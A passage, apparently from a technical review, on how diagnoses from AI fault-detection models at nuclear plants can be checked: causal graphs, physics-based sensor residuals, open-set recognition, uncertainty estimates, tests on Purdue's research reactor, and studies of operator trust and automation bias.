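Large trees weaken the check too. In a plant where almost everything affects everything else, a tree might include 28 of the 30 systems, and $u$ would be close to zero for any diagnosis. Similar events will also have similar trees, so the warning would miss many of the most likely confusions. Calculating $u$ for the second-ranked event as well might help. A diagnosis with 60% of its relevance outside its tree looks much worse if the second-ranked event has only 10% outside its own.

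A failed sensor could still defeat the check. In the earlier example with the failed humidity sensor, all the relevance was on the charging flow, as it should be in a charging line break.

Testing whether the warning works would take fairly little effort, because Shin and Lee's group already has both the trees and a large set of misdiagnoses of the same 15 events.

Someone would also have to check the flow model. *A water treatment case study for quantifying model performance* reports that researchers had previously validated multilevel flow modelling only subjectively and qualitatively. It tests flow models of a hydrocyclone, a device that removes oil from water, against expert statements, simulations and experiments in a pilot plant. Shin, Kang and colleagues designed their model to reflect the flows in their simulator, so a wrong connection in the simulator could also appear in the model.

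Flow models can also trace alarms back to the fault. Song, Reinartz and colleagues do this in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants* to help operators during a flood of alarms. This approach avoids the main problem with the filter because the reasoning doesn't start from the diagnosis model's answer.

### A causal graph for the Ningde plant

A causal graph can also be used to infer faults from symptoms, but it includes probabilities. Bu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System*, had experts draw one for the secondary circuit (the steam and feedwater side) of a reactor at the Ningde plant in China. The graph has 24 possible faults, 141 variables for their consequences and 1,192 causal links. Each link has a strength, such as a 0.9 probability that the outlet pressure of one condensate pump will fall if another shuts down.

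Whenever a new abnormal signal arrives, the program discards every fault that cannot explain all the abnormal signals so far. It then ranks the remaining faults by probability. If a fault acts directly on each signal, its weight is

$$w = b \prod_{\text{abnormal}} a_i \prod_{\text{normal}} (1 - a_i)$$

where $b$ is the probability of the fault before any signals arrive and $a_i$ is the probability that it makes signal $i$ abnormal.

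In a small example from Bu and colleagues, fault 1 has a prior probability of 0.2 and makes signals 3, 5 and 6 abnormal with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. At first, only signal 5 is abnormal, so the weight of fault 1 is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006. Fault 2 can take two forms, with weights of 0.025 and 0.015. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.046 gives the first row of this table.

| Abnormal signals | Fault 1 | Fault 2, first form | Fault 2, second form |
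|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 54% | 33% |
| 5 and 6 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | ruled out | 6% | 94% |

Fault 1 drops out in the last row because the graph has no path from it to signal 7.

The researchers tested the Ningde graph on the plant's simulator, running each of 24 faults once from full power. *A platform for causal knowledge representation and inference in industrial fault diagnosis*, a preprint, follows the failure of a condensate pump. One second after the failure began, a single pressure was low and 16 faults could explain it. The program gave a failed condenser vacuum pump 61% and the correct pump only 36%. At three seconds, a second signal had left three candidates, with the correct pump at 54% and another condensate pump at 46%. At four seconds, only the correct pump remained.

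The program eventually diagnosed all 24 faults correctly, 17 of them as soon as the first abnormal signals arrived. If we treat the runs as a random sample, the true accuracy could still be as low as about 86%. One run per fault also leaves out most of the variation in severity.

A checker that uses the list as a second opinion is safer if it flags a diagnosis only when the graph has ruled it out, rather than whenever the graph ranks a different fault first. In six of the 24 runs, the graph did not rank the correct fault first at the first moment, so flagging by rank would have flagged a correct diagnosis. In the pump failure, flagging only ruled-out faults would have raised no false flag at any point, and after four seconds it would have flagged every wrong diagnosis. Bu and colleagues did not pair the graph with a diagnosis model, so neither rule has a measured catch rate.

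The graph needs no examples of faults, but engineers have to do a lot of work to supply the causes, the links and their strengths, the prior probabilities, and the normal range of each reading. Di Maio and Zio (2017), in *Optimization of a dynamic uncertain causality graph for fault diagnosis*, started from an earlier graph for the same reactor that diagnosed 23 faults from 262 symptoms. They used a search algorithm to select a better set of symptoms, which reduced the computation without losing accuracy. Bu and colleagues still list the accuracy of the expert knowledge as a problem to work on.

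The program assumes that only one root fault occurs at a time. If two faults happen together, there may be no single fault that explains all the signals, and the list is then empty. A crew could take an empty list as a warning that the graph does not cover the event, but they would still have no diagnosis. A missing link in the graph can be worse. If the engineers did not link the real fault to one of the symptoms it produces, the program discards the correct answer and may keep a wrong one.

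A false sensor reading can do the same. The graph gets its pressures, flows and valve positions from the plant's ordinary instruments, and a diagnosis model for the same circuit would use many of the same readings. A false reading may affect the two differently, but neither has a separate measurement to correct it.

### Checking sensors with physical laws

PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, can detect some false readings by comparing sensors with one another. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) explain in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* that the program uses the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to write equations that the readings should satisfy in a healthy plant. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. A residual that is clearly not zero means a sensor or component covered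 by that equation has a fault.

Take a heat exchanger with the same flow of the same liquid on both sides and no heat loss. The hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms:

$$r = (T_{\text{hot,in}} - T_{\text{hot,out}}) - (T_{\text{cold,out}} - T_{\text{cold,in}})$$

Suppose the hot side cools from 300 °C to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 °C to 250 °C. The residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the residual becomes 90 − 100 = −10. This shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty sensor, because an error in any of the four temperature readings could have the same effect.

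PRO-AID uses several residuals to narrow down the possible faults. Some of them replace a real sensor's reading with a virtual one calculated from other readings. A faulty sensor disturbs only the residuals that depend on it, and the pattern of disturbed and undisturbed residuals is the fault's signature.

Dave and colleagues tried this on a working test loop filled with molten sodium. The operators added 10 °C to the reading of a thermocouple at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became active, and their combination matched only a fault in that thermocouple. The delay came from a statistical test that prevents noise from activating a residual. The experiment covered one artificial fault in a small loop, but it used real equipment, and a checker based on explanation patterns could miss this kind of steady sensor error.

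The program and a neural network need different data. Engineers fit the program's component models to measurements from normal operation, which plants have in abundance. Argonne now describes the piping and instrumentation diagram as the only plant-specific input the user must supply. The program assembles a model from a library of pumps, valves, heat exchangers and other components, and a second AI model can convert an image of the diagram into the program's input file. Engineers would still need to check that file, because a misread connection could produce a wrong equation.

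Argonne has used PRO-AID with data from two American utilities and in simulator studies with plant operators, but its description of this work gives no catch rate or false-flag rate.

PRO-AID can check a part of the plant only if that part has enough sensors to form an equation. If two faults disturb the same residuals, PRO-AID cannot separate them by signature alone, and measurement uncertainty may hide a small fault. PRO-AID identifies a faulty component or sensor, so someone has to work out which abnormal operating procedure corresponds to that fault.

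In a power plant, PRO-AID would share most of its flow, pressure and temperature sensors with the diagnosis model. This is less of a weakness than for the other checkers because PRO-AID's equations also test the sensors. When it finds a failed sensor, it removes that sensor and recalculates the virtual sensors. It could still be misled if several related sensors drifted together in a way that kept the equations balanced.

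### Leaving the decision out of the language model's hands

Dave and colleagues added GPT-4, a large language model, to explain PRO-AID's results. PRO-AID finds the fault from the residuals. A separate program then gives the language model the list of sensors, faults and residuals, and the operator can ask questions in ordinary language.

The explanations still need checking. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 correctly explained that their signatures did not match. But it listed faults 1 to 4 and 7 to 9, with 6 as the diagnosis, and did not mention a fault 5. In another answer, it correctly concluded that a sensor was working normally, but the reasons it gave hardly supported this, since it had noted that the sensor's readings were becoming less consistent.

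A language model that also chooses the diagnosis can make it less accurate. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models on summarized readings from 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, with and without the answer of an ordinary statistical classifier. The language models averaged 64.7% accuracy without the classifier's answer and 77.4% with it, while the classifier alone was 83.3% accurate.

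The main problem was that the language models often did not follow correct advice from the classifier. In 295 cases the classifier was right where the language model alone had been wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The models abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in only 15 of 99 cases. Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help, and accuracy was 76.1%. In a smaller test with four of the models, more reasoning effort did not clearly remove the gap between the two error rates. Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes for the two sources to disagree often, so the size of the gap may not carry over to better classifiers.

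A language model could check the classifier by diagnosing each run on its own and flagging every disagreement. Based on Kim's counts, it would catch at least 99 of the classifier's 175 errors (57%) and wrongly flag 295 of the classifier's 875 correct answers (34%).

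## Events the model was never trained on, and data from real reactors

When the Ningde causal graph returns an empty list of candidates, the crew can at least tell that the event is unfamiliar. An ordinary diagnosis model gives no such warning, so it misdiagnoses every unseen event unless a separate check detects it. Researchers test such checks by leaving a simulated event out of the training data and counting how often the check flags it. In one such test from 2024, the check flagged the omitted event 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the event and on a detail of the network's design. Studies with real reactor data are rarer, and the data in the two described below include no real faults.

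### Letting a model answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition is classification in which "none of the above" is a possible answer. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, conclude that it suits problems where no training set can cover every class, which is true of faults in a large plant. Ordinary anomaly detection can detect that something is abnormal but can't tell one known fault from another, as *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) points out in a study of nuclear plant sensors. An open-set method has to identify known faults and also recognize when a fault is none of them.

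Detecting an event the model was never trained on requires a measure of how unfamiliar a case is, and a limit for that measure. The measure can be the distance from the typical examples of each known event, or the reconstruction error, which is how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the new readings. Some methods fit a curve to the most extreme training examples and use it to convert a distance into a tail probability, which estimates how rarely a genuine example of an event would lie that far out.

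One way to set the limit is to choose the false-flag rate first. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* does this with reconstruction errors from a separate calibration set. With 999 calibration examples and a chosen rate of 1%, the limit is the 990th smallest error. If new cases resemble the calibration examples, about 1% of them will exceed the limit. This rate applies to a single window of data, and the researchers found that simply counting flagged windows could produce too many false flags over a whole run.

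An open-set method can err by rejecting a known condition or by accepting an unknown fault as a known condition. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) keeps separate rates for these errors because the first adds to the operators' workload, while the second can lead to wrong decisions.

### Leaving out one accident at a time

Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tested a method named OpenMax at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. OpenMax works on a finished diagnosis model without retraining it:

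1. Take the training examples that the model classifies correctly and record their raw scores (before softmax).
2. Calculate the average scores for each known accident and the distance of each example from that average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these distances. A setting called η determines how many of them count as extreme.
4. For a new case, use the curve for each accident $n$ to find $\omega_n$, the probability that a genuine example would lie closer to the average.
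5. Move part of each raw score $v_n$ to a new score $v'_0$ for "unknown", then apply softmax to all the revised scores.

$$v'_n = (1-\omega_n)\,v_n \qquad v'_0 = \sum_n \omega_n v_n$$

Suppose a model is trained to recognize two accidents and gives them raw scores of 6 and 1. Softmax alone assigns 99.3% to the first accident. If the case lies far from both averages, with $\omega$ at 0.99 and 1, the revised scores are 0.06 and 0, and "unknown" gets 6.94. Softmax now assigns 99.8% to "unknown". A genuine example of the first accident might have scores of 8 and 1, with $\omega$ at 0.05 and 1. Softmax then assigns 99.7% to the first accident.

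The researchers simulated three kinds of accident in a 900-megawatt pressurised water reactor: a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture and a main steam line break. They varied the size and location of the break to produce 81 simulated accidents, and cut each into 31 overlapping five-minute windows of 19 signals. They trained models on two of the three kinds of accident and tested whether OpenMax recognised the third as unknown. For each kind left out, they built three models that differed only in their activation function, the formula each hidden neuron applies to its input.

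| Accident left out of training | ELU | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steam line break | 99.06% | 37.77% | 89.38% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenMax rarely flagged known accidents as unknown. All nine models identified the known accidents with 100% accuracy before it was applied, and their accuracy never fell by more than 1.43 percentage points afterwards. Because they all started with the same score, an ordinary test would not have revealed that one of them would miss more than six in ten steam line breaks.

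Kim and colleagues leave the cause of this failure to further research, but their formulas suggest two possibilities. The first is the distance measure, which multiplies the ordinary distance between two sets of scores by one minus their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when both sets point in the same direction, which makes the result zero. If the average scores for an accident are 8 and 1, a case with scores of 12 and 1.5 has a distance of zero, so an unseen event that raises both scores in proportion looks typical of that accident. The second possibility is negative scores. With scores of −4 and −9 and both values of $\omega$ at 1, the known accidents end up with 0 each and "unknown" with −13. Softmax then splits the probability evenly between the two known accidents, although the case resembles neither.

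The table also shows the results for the best value of η, which the researchers found by trying several and comparing average accuracy, including accuracy on the left-out accident. Nobody can tune η this way for an unforeseen event. The researchers suggest choosing it by treating a known event as unseen, which is sensible, but a fair test would then need another left-out event. Three severe accidents are also an easier test than a plant's many abnormal events.

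### Confirming a diagnosis at Chosun University

*Development of Diagnostic and Prognostic Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant*, a master's thesis at Chosun University (Kim, 2022), puts one check before the diagnosis of abnormal events and another after it. Both checks use variational autoencoders, the type of network that Oh and Jeong trained on activation maps, but here they reconstruct ten-second sequences of 139 plant readings. *Development of a diagnostic algorithm for abnormal situations*, a journal article on the same approach, describes the autoencoders as assistance networks for the main diagnosis network.

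For each reading $x_i$, the autoencoder gives an expected value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual readings, which the published values suggest is an average over all $D$ readings:

$$A = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

If the score exceeds the limit, the operator sees the message "Unknown event occurrence". The limit is the average score on the training data plus three standard deviations, which comes to 0.923.

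With that limit, an unseen event that affects only a few instruments could go unnoticed because the score is an average over 139 readings, though an event that affects many readings should be easy to notice. If every spread is 1, a perfect reconstruction scores 0.919, only 0.004 below the limit. If one reading were then wrong by its entire range and the other 138 were perfect, the score would rise by 0.5/139, or 0.0036, and stay below the limit. The thesis does not give the spreads, but they were probably close to 1, because the limits for all its networks are between 0.920 and 0.934.

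Kim simulated 20 abnormal events with 5% noise added to all the data, trained the networks on 15 and kept five unseen. The first check distinguished known from unseen events with 96.72% accuracy over 57,309 test sequences, of which 9,322 came from unseen events. Accuracy alone is not very informative here, because a checker that called every event known would have scored 83.7%. The thesis does not report the share of unseen-event sequences the check caught, but the roughly 1,880 errors put it between 80%, if all were missed unseen events, and 100%, if all were false flags. In the latter case, the check would have wrongly flagged 3.9% of the known-event sequences.

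Two features of the test make even these bounds less certain. Of the 49 runs with unseen events, 36 were steam generator tube leaks and only one was the loss of a charging pump. The thesis also reports using 115 of the 149 test runs to determine the limits. Only 100 runs were of known events, so at least 15 runs of supposedly unseen events helped set the limits they were meant to test.

If the first check treats an event as known, the main network diagnoses it and the confirmation function checks the diagnosis. This function has 16 more autoencoders, one for each known event and one for normal operation. It selects the autoencoder for the diagnosed event and checks whether that autoencoder can rebuild the current readings. If the score is below the limit, the diagnosis is confirmed. If not, the program tries the next most probable event.

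This check is more specific than the first because the readings have to resemble one particular event, not just something in the training data. It also differs from the Ulsan group's consistency check, which examines only the model's output probabilities. Kim reports 98.44% accuracy for the confirmation function but again gives no catch rate. The individual autoencoders scored from 0.934 (for a pressurizer pressure channel that fails low) to 0.999 (for a dropped control rod) at separating their own event from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

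When the real event is unseen, each additional event tried is another chance to accept a wrong diagnosis. If 15 autoencoders each wrongly accepted an unseen event 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would accept it 54% of the time. Stopping after two or three attempts and reporting an unknown event would reduce this risk.

### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to train several networks and check whether they agree. Networks that start from different random weights learn slightly different boundaries between events. They should agree on inputs close to the training examples, but they can differ more on inputs further away.

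Two numbers describe the result. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. Mutual information is the part that comes from disagreement between the $M$ networks:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the set of probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $H$ is entropy. The following example has two networks and two events.

| First network | Second network | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
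|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1% and 99% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, both networks give uncertain diagnoses because the readings are ambiguous, and waiting for more data may help. In the second, the networks give confident but conflicting diagnoses, which suggests an unfamiliar event. A crew would hope to see the last row for a known event, but an unseen event can also produce it, because the networks learned from the same simulator runs and may misclassify the event as the same known one. NC State's *UQ of ML*, a research group's page on uncertainty in machine learning, calls robustness outside the training data a grand challenge.

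Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection*, combined entropy and mutual information with Shapley values to find which readings contribute to a model's accuracy and which to its uncertainty. This could help a control room crew decide which instrument to check first, for example a level transmitter that accounts for most of the uncertainty. An earlier master's project on the same problem, Kotla's *Uncertainty-aware and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors* (2023), also used LIME.

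Both studies aimed to identify human errors, and both used data from a physical test bed rather than a simulator or a reactor. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the combination could explain errors better to operators, which is a weaker claim than saying it catches a certain share of misdiagnoses or unseen events.

### When an unseen event looks familiar

Distance, reconstruction error and disagreement all measure whether the readings are unfamiliar, not whether the diagnosis is wrong. A leak from a pipe that the simulator runs never included may produce almost the same readings as a leak from a neighbouring pipe that they did include. All three methods would then probably accept the wrong diagnosis. This does little harm if both leaks require closing the same valves, but if the crew isolates the wrong line, the leak continues.

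A known event at an unusual power level can also look unfamiliar, as the turbine trip from 50% power did in the Iowa State study. Noise has the same effect. If engineers set the limit for "unknown" using clean simulator data, noise in the plant could push nearly every event over it, and the crew would see the message so often that it would be useless. Kim added noise to the Chosun data to make them more like real plant signals.

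### What researchers have tested on a real reactor

Two 2025 studies used recordings from PUR-1, the research reactor at Purdue University. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* explains that real recordings contain outliers, missing values and noise, and that they vary because operators handle the reactor differently. That study monitored four radiation detectors and two measures of reactor power. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) looked for falsified signals. Someone who falsifies readings can mislead both a diagnosis model and any checker that shares its sensors.

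Both studies trained their networks only on normal operation and inserted the anomalies afterwards.

| | Radiation detectors | Falsified signals |
|---|---|---|
| Real normal operation | about 50,000 seconds for training | 200,000 seconds, 60% of it for training |
| Real disturbances in the tests | none | 9 power changes and 11 rapid shutdowns |
| Inserted anomalies | a drifting detector, a single spike and overlapping spikes | false shutdowns, made from recordings of real ones |
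| Real faults | none | none |

The radiation study used an autoencoder with attention, which gives each signal and each second a weight. When the researchers made one detector drift, its weights moved away from those of the other signals. For a 50-second spike, the weights marked the right detector and missed only the first three and last two seconds. However, the researchers judged the results by comparing the weights and set no alarm threshold, so the study has no catch rate or false-flag rate. They also inserted all the anomalies into the same 300-second recording.

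One inserted spike passed as normal because the detector above the reactor pool read slightly too high while the neutron count was also elevated. Radiation at the pool rises with reactor power, so the combination looked ordinary. A similar spike earlier in the recording stood out because the power had not risen. The problem of familiar-looking events therefore also occurs with real data.

Dahm and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead from eight signals. A large difference between the predicted and reported counts suggests that the signals are inconsistent with each other. They averaged this difference over five seconds to catch sudden changes and over a minute to catch subtle ones. They then tested the method on recordings in which one, two or five signals falsely showed the reactor shutting down.

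The method flagged about 81% of the falsified seconds and no genuine seconds in those recordings. Most of the missed seconds came at the start, before the false values differed much from the real ones. Once the reported power began to fall, the method detected the false shutdown every time. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the seconds in normal operation and about the same share in the real shutdowns. That is about 46 seconds in an average run of an hour and a half. The researchers do not say which recordings they used to optimize the limits, so new recordings might give somewhat worse results.

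Simple rules about how signals should agree helped identify which signals were false. One rule compares the neutron count with its reported rate of change. When only the count was false, every flagged point broke this rule, but when both signals were false, none did. A rule can expose a false signal only by comparing it with something genuine. Dahm and colleagues assume that their network receives the same data as the operators.

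These results show that a network can learn normal operation from a real reactor's noisy data and still produce few false flags, even during rapid power changes. They are much weaker evidence about diagnosis in a power plant. PUR-1 has a licensed power of 10 kilowatts, and its core sits in an open pool. Neither study tested whether a model could tell one fault from another. An inserted anomaly also changes only the chosen signals, whereas a real leak would gradually affect many others.

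Power plants could narrow this gap without waiting for faults, because they already record years of normal operation. Engineers could take the Chosun autoencoder for normal operation, which was trained on simulator data, and run it on recordings from the plant that the simulator models. If it flagged much of the normal data as unfamiliar, the limits set on simulator runs would be unusable in that plant. A low rate of false alarms would be encouraging, but it would not show how the other 15 autoencoders perform during real abnormal events.

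## What operators do with a checked diagnosis

The operator still decides whether to open the procedure that the diagnosis calls for, however good the checker is. Researchers who design displays for this decision often say they want to increase the operator's trust, but more trust does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. The papers presenting two such displays for nuclear control rooms report no tests with operators. Idaho National Laboratory has studied plant staff but mainly collected opinions and usability data. The best numbers on this harm come from medicine, where a faulty aid reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points.

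### More trust and well-placed trust

A test has to measure both the share of correct diagnoses that operators accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject, because operators could accept every diagnosis and catch none of the model's mistakes, or reject every diagnosis and get no help from it.

Suppose 20 operators each judge eight correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, first without explanations and then, on similar cases, with them.

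| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 128 of 160 (80%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All diagnoses accepted | 144 of 200 (72%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Right decisions | 152 of 200 (76%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

In this invented example, trust and the share of correct decisions both rise, but the operators miss nearly twice as many misdiagnoses. A study that reported only trust or overall accuracy would make the explanations look successful.

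In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) use the term trust calibration for the match between people's trust in a system and how trustworthy it is. They note that computer scientists often claim, without testing it, that people can understand an explanation, or test this on very few people. For their online study, they asked 196 people to rate better and worse image classifiers. A plant operator has a harder task, because they must decide which of a single model's diagnoses to believe.

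Trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to find out what affects trust in AI at nuclear plants. They cite a meta-analysis in which people trusted AI more when it was reliable, but its reputation and human-like qualities also predicted trust.

Some papers claim greater operator trust without evidence from operators. In *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, Najar and Wang (2024) trained a network to classify a break in a reactor's cooling circuit as small, medium or large, and it was right on 93.9% of the test data. They then calculated Shapley values for its inputs and concluded that the model's performance and transparency establish operator trust. The paper reports no test with operators.

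### Two displays that make the operator the checker

Park, Yun and colleagues of Chosun University designed a display that sets out the evidence for each diagnosis. They describe it in *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (2020). The system works from 46 readings and covers 20 simulated abnormal events:

1. An autoencoder checks whether the readings resemble the training data.
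2. Another autoencoder, trained only on normal operation, checks whether the plant is in an abnormal state.
3. A LightGBM classifier names the event.
4. An autoencoder trained on that event tests whether it can rebuild the current readings.
5. If-then rules check which of the event's expected symptoms are present.
6. SHAP calculates how much each reading contributed to the diagnosis.

The operator sees the results on four panels. The first lists the outcomes of the first five steps, mostly as alarm lights, and the second plots the symptom readings for the diagnosed event. The third lists the readings that contributed at least 10% to the diagnosis, followed by those that contributed 1% to 10%. The fourth gives more detail about these readings.

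Park and colleagues chose all 46 readings from the expected symptoms of the 20 events. The explanation therefore can't confuse an operator by including a system that no procedure mentions, as the Ulsan group's model did with essential service water. But the symptom list and the graphs cover only the event the model has named. A symptom turns red when it is present, so the sign of a misdiagnosis may be a symptom that hasn't turned red, which an operator under pressure could easily overlook.

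The paper demonstrates the display on one correctly diagnosed event, a relief valve opening on the pressurizer. It says that explanations are "expected" to increase trust and that the display should reduce human error, but it doesn't report testing either claim with operators.

Cho and Lee's 2026 design, which compares the diagnosis with the procedure's entry conditions, follows the order of an operator's reasoning. They based that order on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for analysing human error and on the decision ladder, a model of how people get from noticing an alarm to taking action. In their conference slides, the design answers three questions: whether the operator can trust the symptoms, which abnormal state is most likely, and how urgent the situation is.

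The screen shows the most likely diagnosis first, then the time left before the plant trips, the systems that contributed to the diagnosis, and finally the evidence for checking it. A table marks each entry condition as true or false, which makes a missing symptom easier to notice than an unlit alarm. The screen lists faulty signals only if the program has found any.

Cho and Lee stress that operators should compare several candidate diagnoses instead of receiving a single answer. However, the screen hides the other candidates until the operator selects the top one. A button beside the top candidate opens the corresponding procedure, so a hurried operator could go straight there without seeing an alternative. That would be a serious problem if the right procedure often ranked second, as it did in the cases that Kim and colleagues' consistency check flagged. Showing the top two candidates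 together would avoid this.

No operators have tested this design either. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness (how well they understand the state of the plant), response time and diagnostic accuracy. The accuracy results will not show whether operators catch misdiagnoses unless some diagnoses on the screen are wrong.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

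Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews the evidence on both. Adam Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington, presented the paper in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. It concerns engineers who use AI to review safety documents, but most of its evidence comes from people who had to decide quickly. These are the main medical results that Stein reports:

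| People and task | Aid | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in 13 US states, diagnosing patients from case descriptions | accurate AI | up 2.9 to 4.4 points |
| The same study | systematically biased AI | down 11.3 points |
| The same study | biased AI with explanations | down 9.1 points |
| Hospital residents, reading heart traces | deliberately inaccurate computer readings | from 57% to 48% |

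Across other controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

People may still be better off with an aid than without one. In the 13-state study, the harm from biased AI was about four times the smaller estimate of the benefit from accurate AI. If the two effects simply averaged out, an aid would do net harm only when it gave biased advice in more than about one case in five. A diagnosis model that was right 99% of the time in the plant would be well within that limit. But the plant couldn't count on its operators to catch the other 1%, because in those cases the aid makes them more likely to choose the wrong answer.

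In aviation experiments, pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Stein gives no numbers for these experiments, but the results are a good reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

Stein also describes a case that more closely resembles a control room, because soldiers had to judge a machine's classification quickly with little other evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated system misclassified two friendly aircraft, and Patriot missile crews fired on them, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and to training that had not stressed independent checks enough.

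Stein lists process control among the fields in which researchers have studied automation bias but gives no figures for it, and none of the experiments above involved plant operators. Nuclear crews can check a diagnosis against the written entry conditions in their procedures, and colleagues can object to it. The procedures probably help, since they give the crew something definite to compare with the diagnosis. Colleagues may help less than one would expect, since in one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Experts are less susceptible to automation bias than novices, but they are not immune. People who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

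### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In the 13-state study, explanations reduced the harm from biased AI from 11.3 to 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. That fits the earlier experiment with photographs, in which heat maps did not help people notice wrong answers. The explanation an operator sees differs from both because it names instruments that the operator knows and can compare with a procedure. It might work better for that reason, but someone would have to test it with misdiagnoses.

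An explanation can also be wrong. Idaho's maintenance tool, VIPER, uses language models to explain its results and screens. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, had one of these models describe the main screen. It described a panel that did not exist. It also expanded the label "DT" as "decision tree" and, when describing another chart, as "digital thermometer". In VIPER, DT means differential temperature, a key reading for diagnosing a fouled waterbox (a chamber at the end of the condenser that can clog with debris). The researchers still counted the description containing "decision tree" as correct.

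VIPER colours each sentence of such an answer to show how well reference documents support it. Green means support and yellow means neutral, but a sentence that contradicts the documents has no colour. The user has to notice the missing colour, as with the unlit symptom on the Chosun display. Yamani and colleagues are running experiments on how colour coding affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. These could show whether a more visible warning works better.

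### "Trust but verify" at Idaho National Laboratory

At the Salem and Hope Creek plants, VIPER diagnoses faults in the circulating water system, which supplies cooling water to the condenser. Its users are maintenance staff, who usually have much more time than a control room crew. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built their "trust but verify" framework on the observation that plant staff don't base a decision on a single source. Under their definition, a person follows the model's recommendation but also evaluates other information.

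The tool shows the model's confidence, whether the readings resemble the training data, and LIME or SHAP scores on the same screen as the diagnosis. Users can also compare current values with trends and past data. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports a user evaluation of an earlier version. Users treated the model as one more source of data and were more likely to trust it once they could verify other information.

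This sensibly describes how careful people work, but it doesn't show that they catch mistakes. Operators see the model's diagnosis before they look at the data to check it, and most of that data comes from the same sensors the model uses.

The laboratory has published three further studies of the tool.

| Study | Participants | What they did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2023 | 32 attendees, probably not the intended users | saw a simplified version | stated trust and comfort |
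| Innovation week at the utility, 2024 | 14 to 24 employees per question | watched a demonstration of 2 to 5 minutes | opinions on content, design and future research |
| Usability study, 2024 | 7 people familiar with nuclear maintenance | told a researcher how to operate the tool for them | usability, workload and situation awareness |

In the conference survey, 27 of the 32 people agreed that the tool gave them enough information to trust its recommendation, and 28 agreed that the chart of relevance scores made them feel more comfortable with it. But the survey did not test whether they could tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one, so the chart may have increased their confidence in both. When asked whether they would trust the model over their own conclusion, seven agreed, nine disagreed and 16 were neutral. The pilots' behaviour in the simulator suggests that such answers are poor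 predictors of what people would do.

The utility's employees mostly liked the tool, and at least three control room operators gave extensive feedback. In 17 of 22 responses, people said it contained no unnecessary information. Given two options for the laboratory's next experiment, seven people chose one on trust and five chose one on whether the diagnosis helps with decisions. Some suggested that users should reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's, because trust would grow if the two kept matching.

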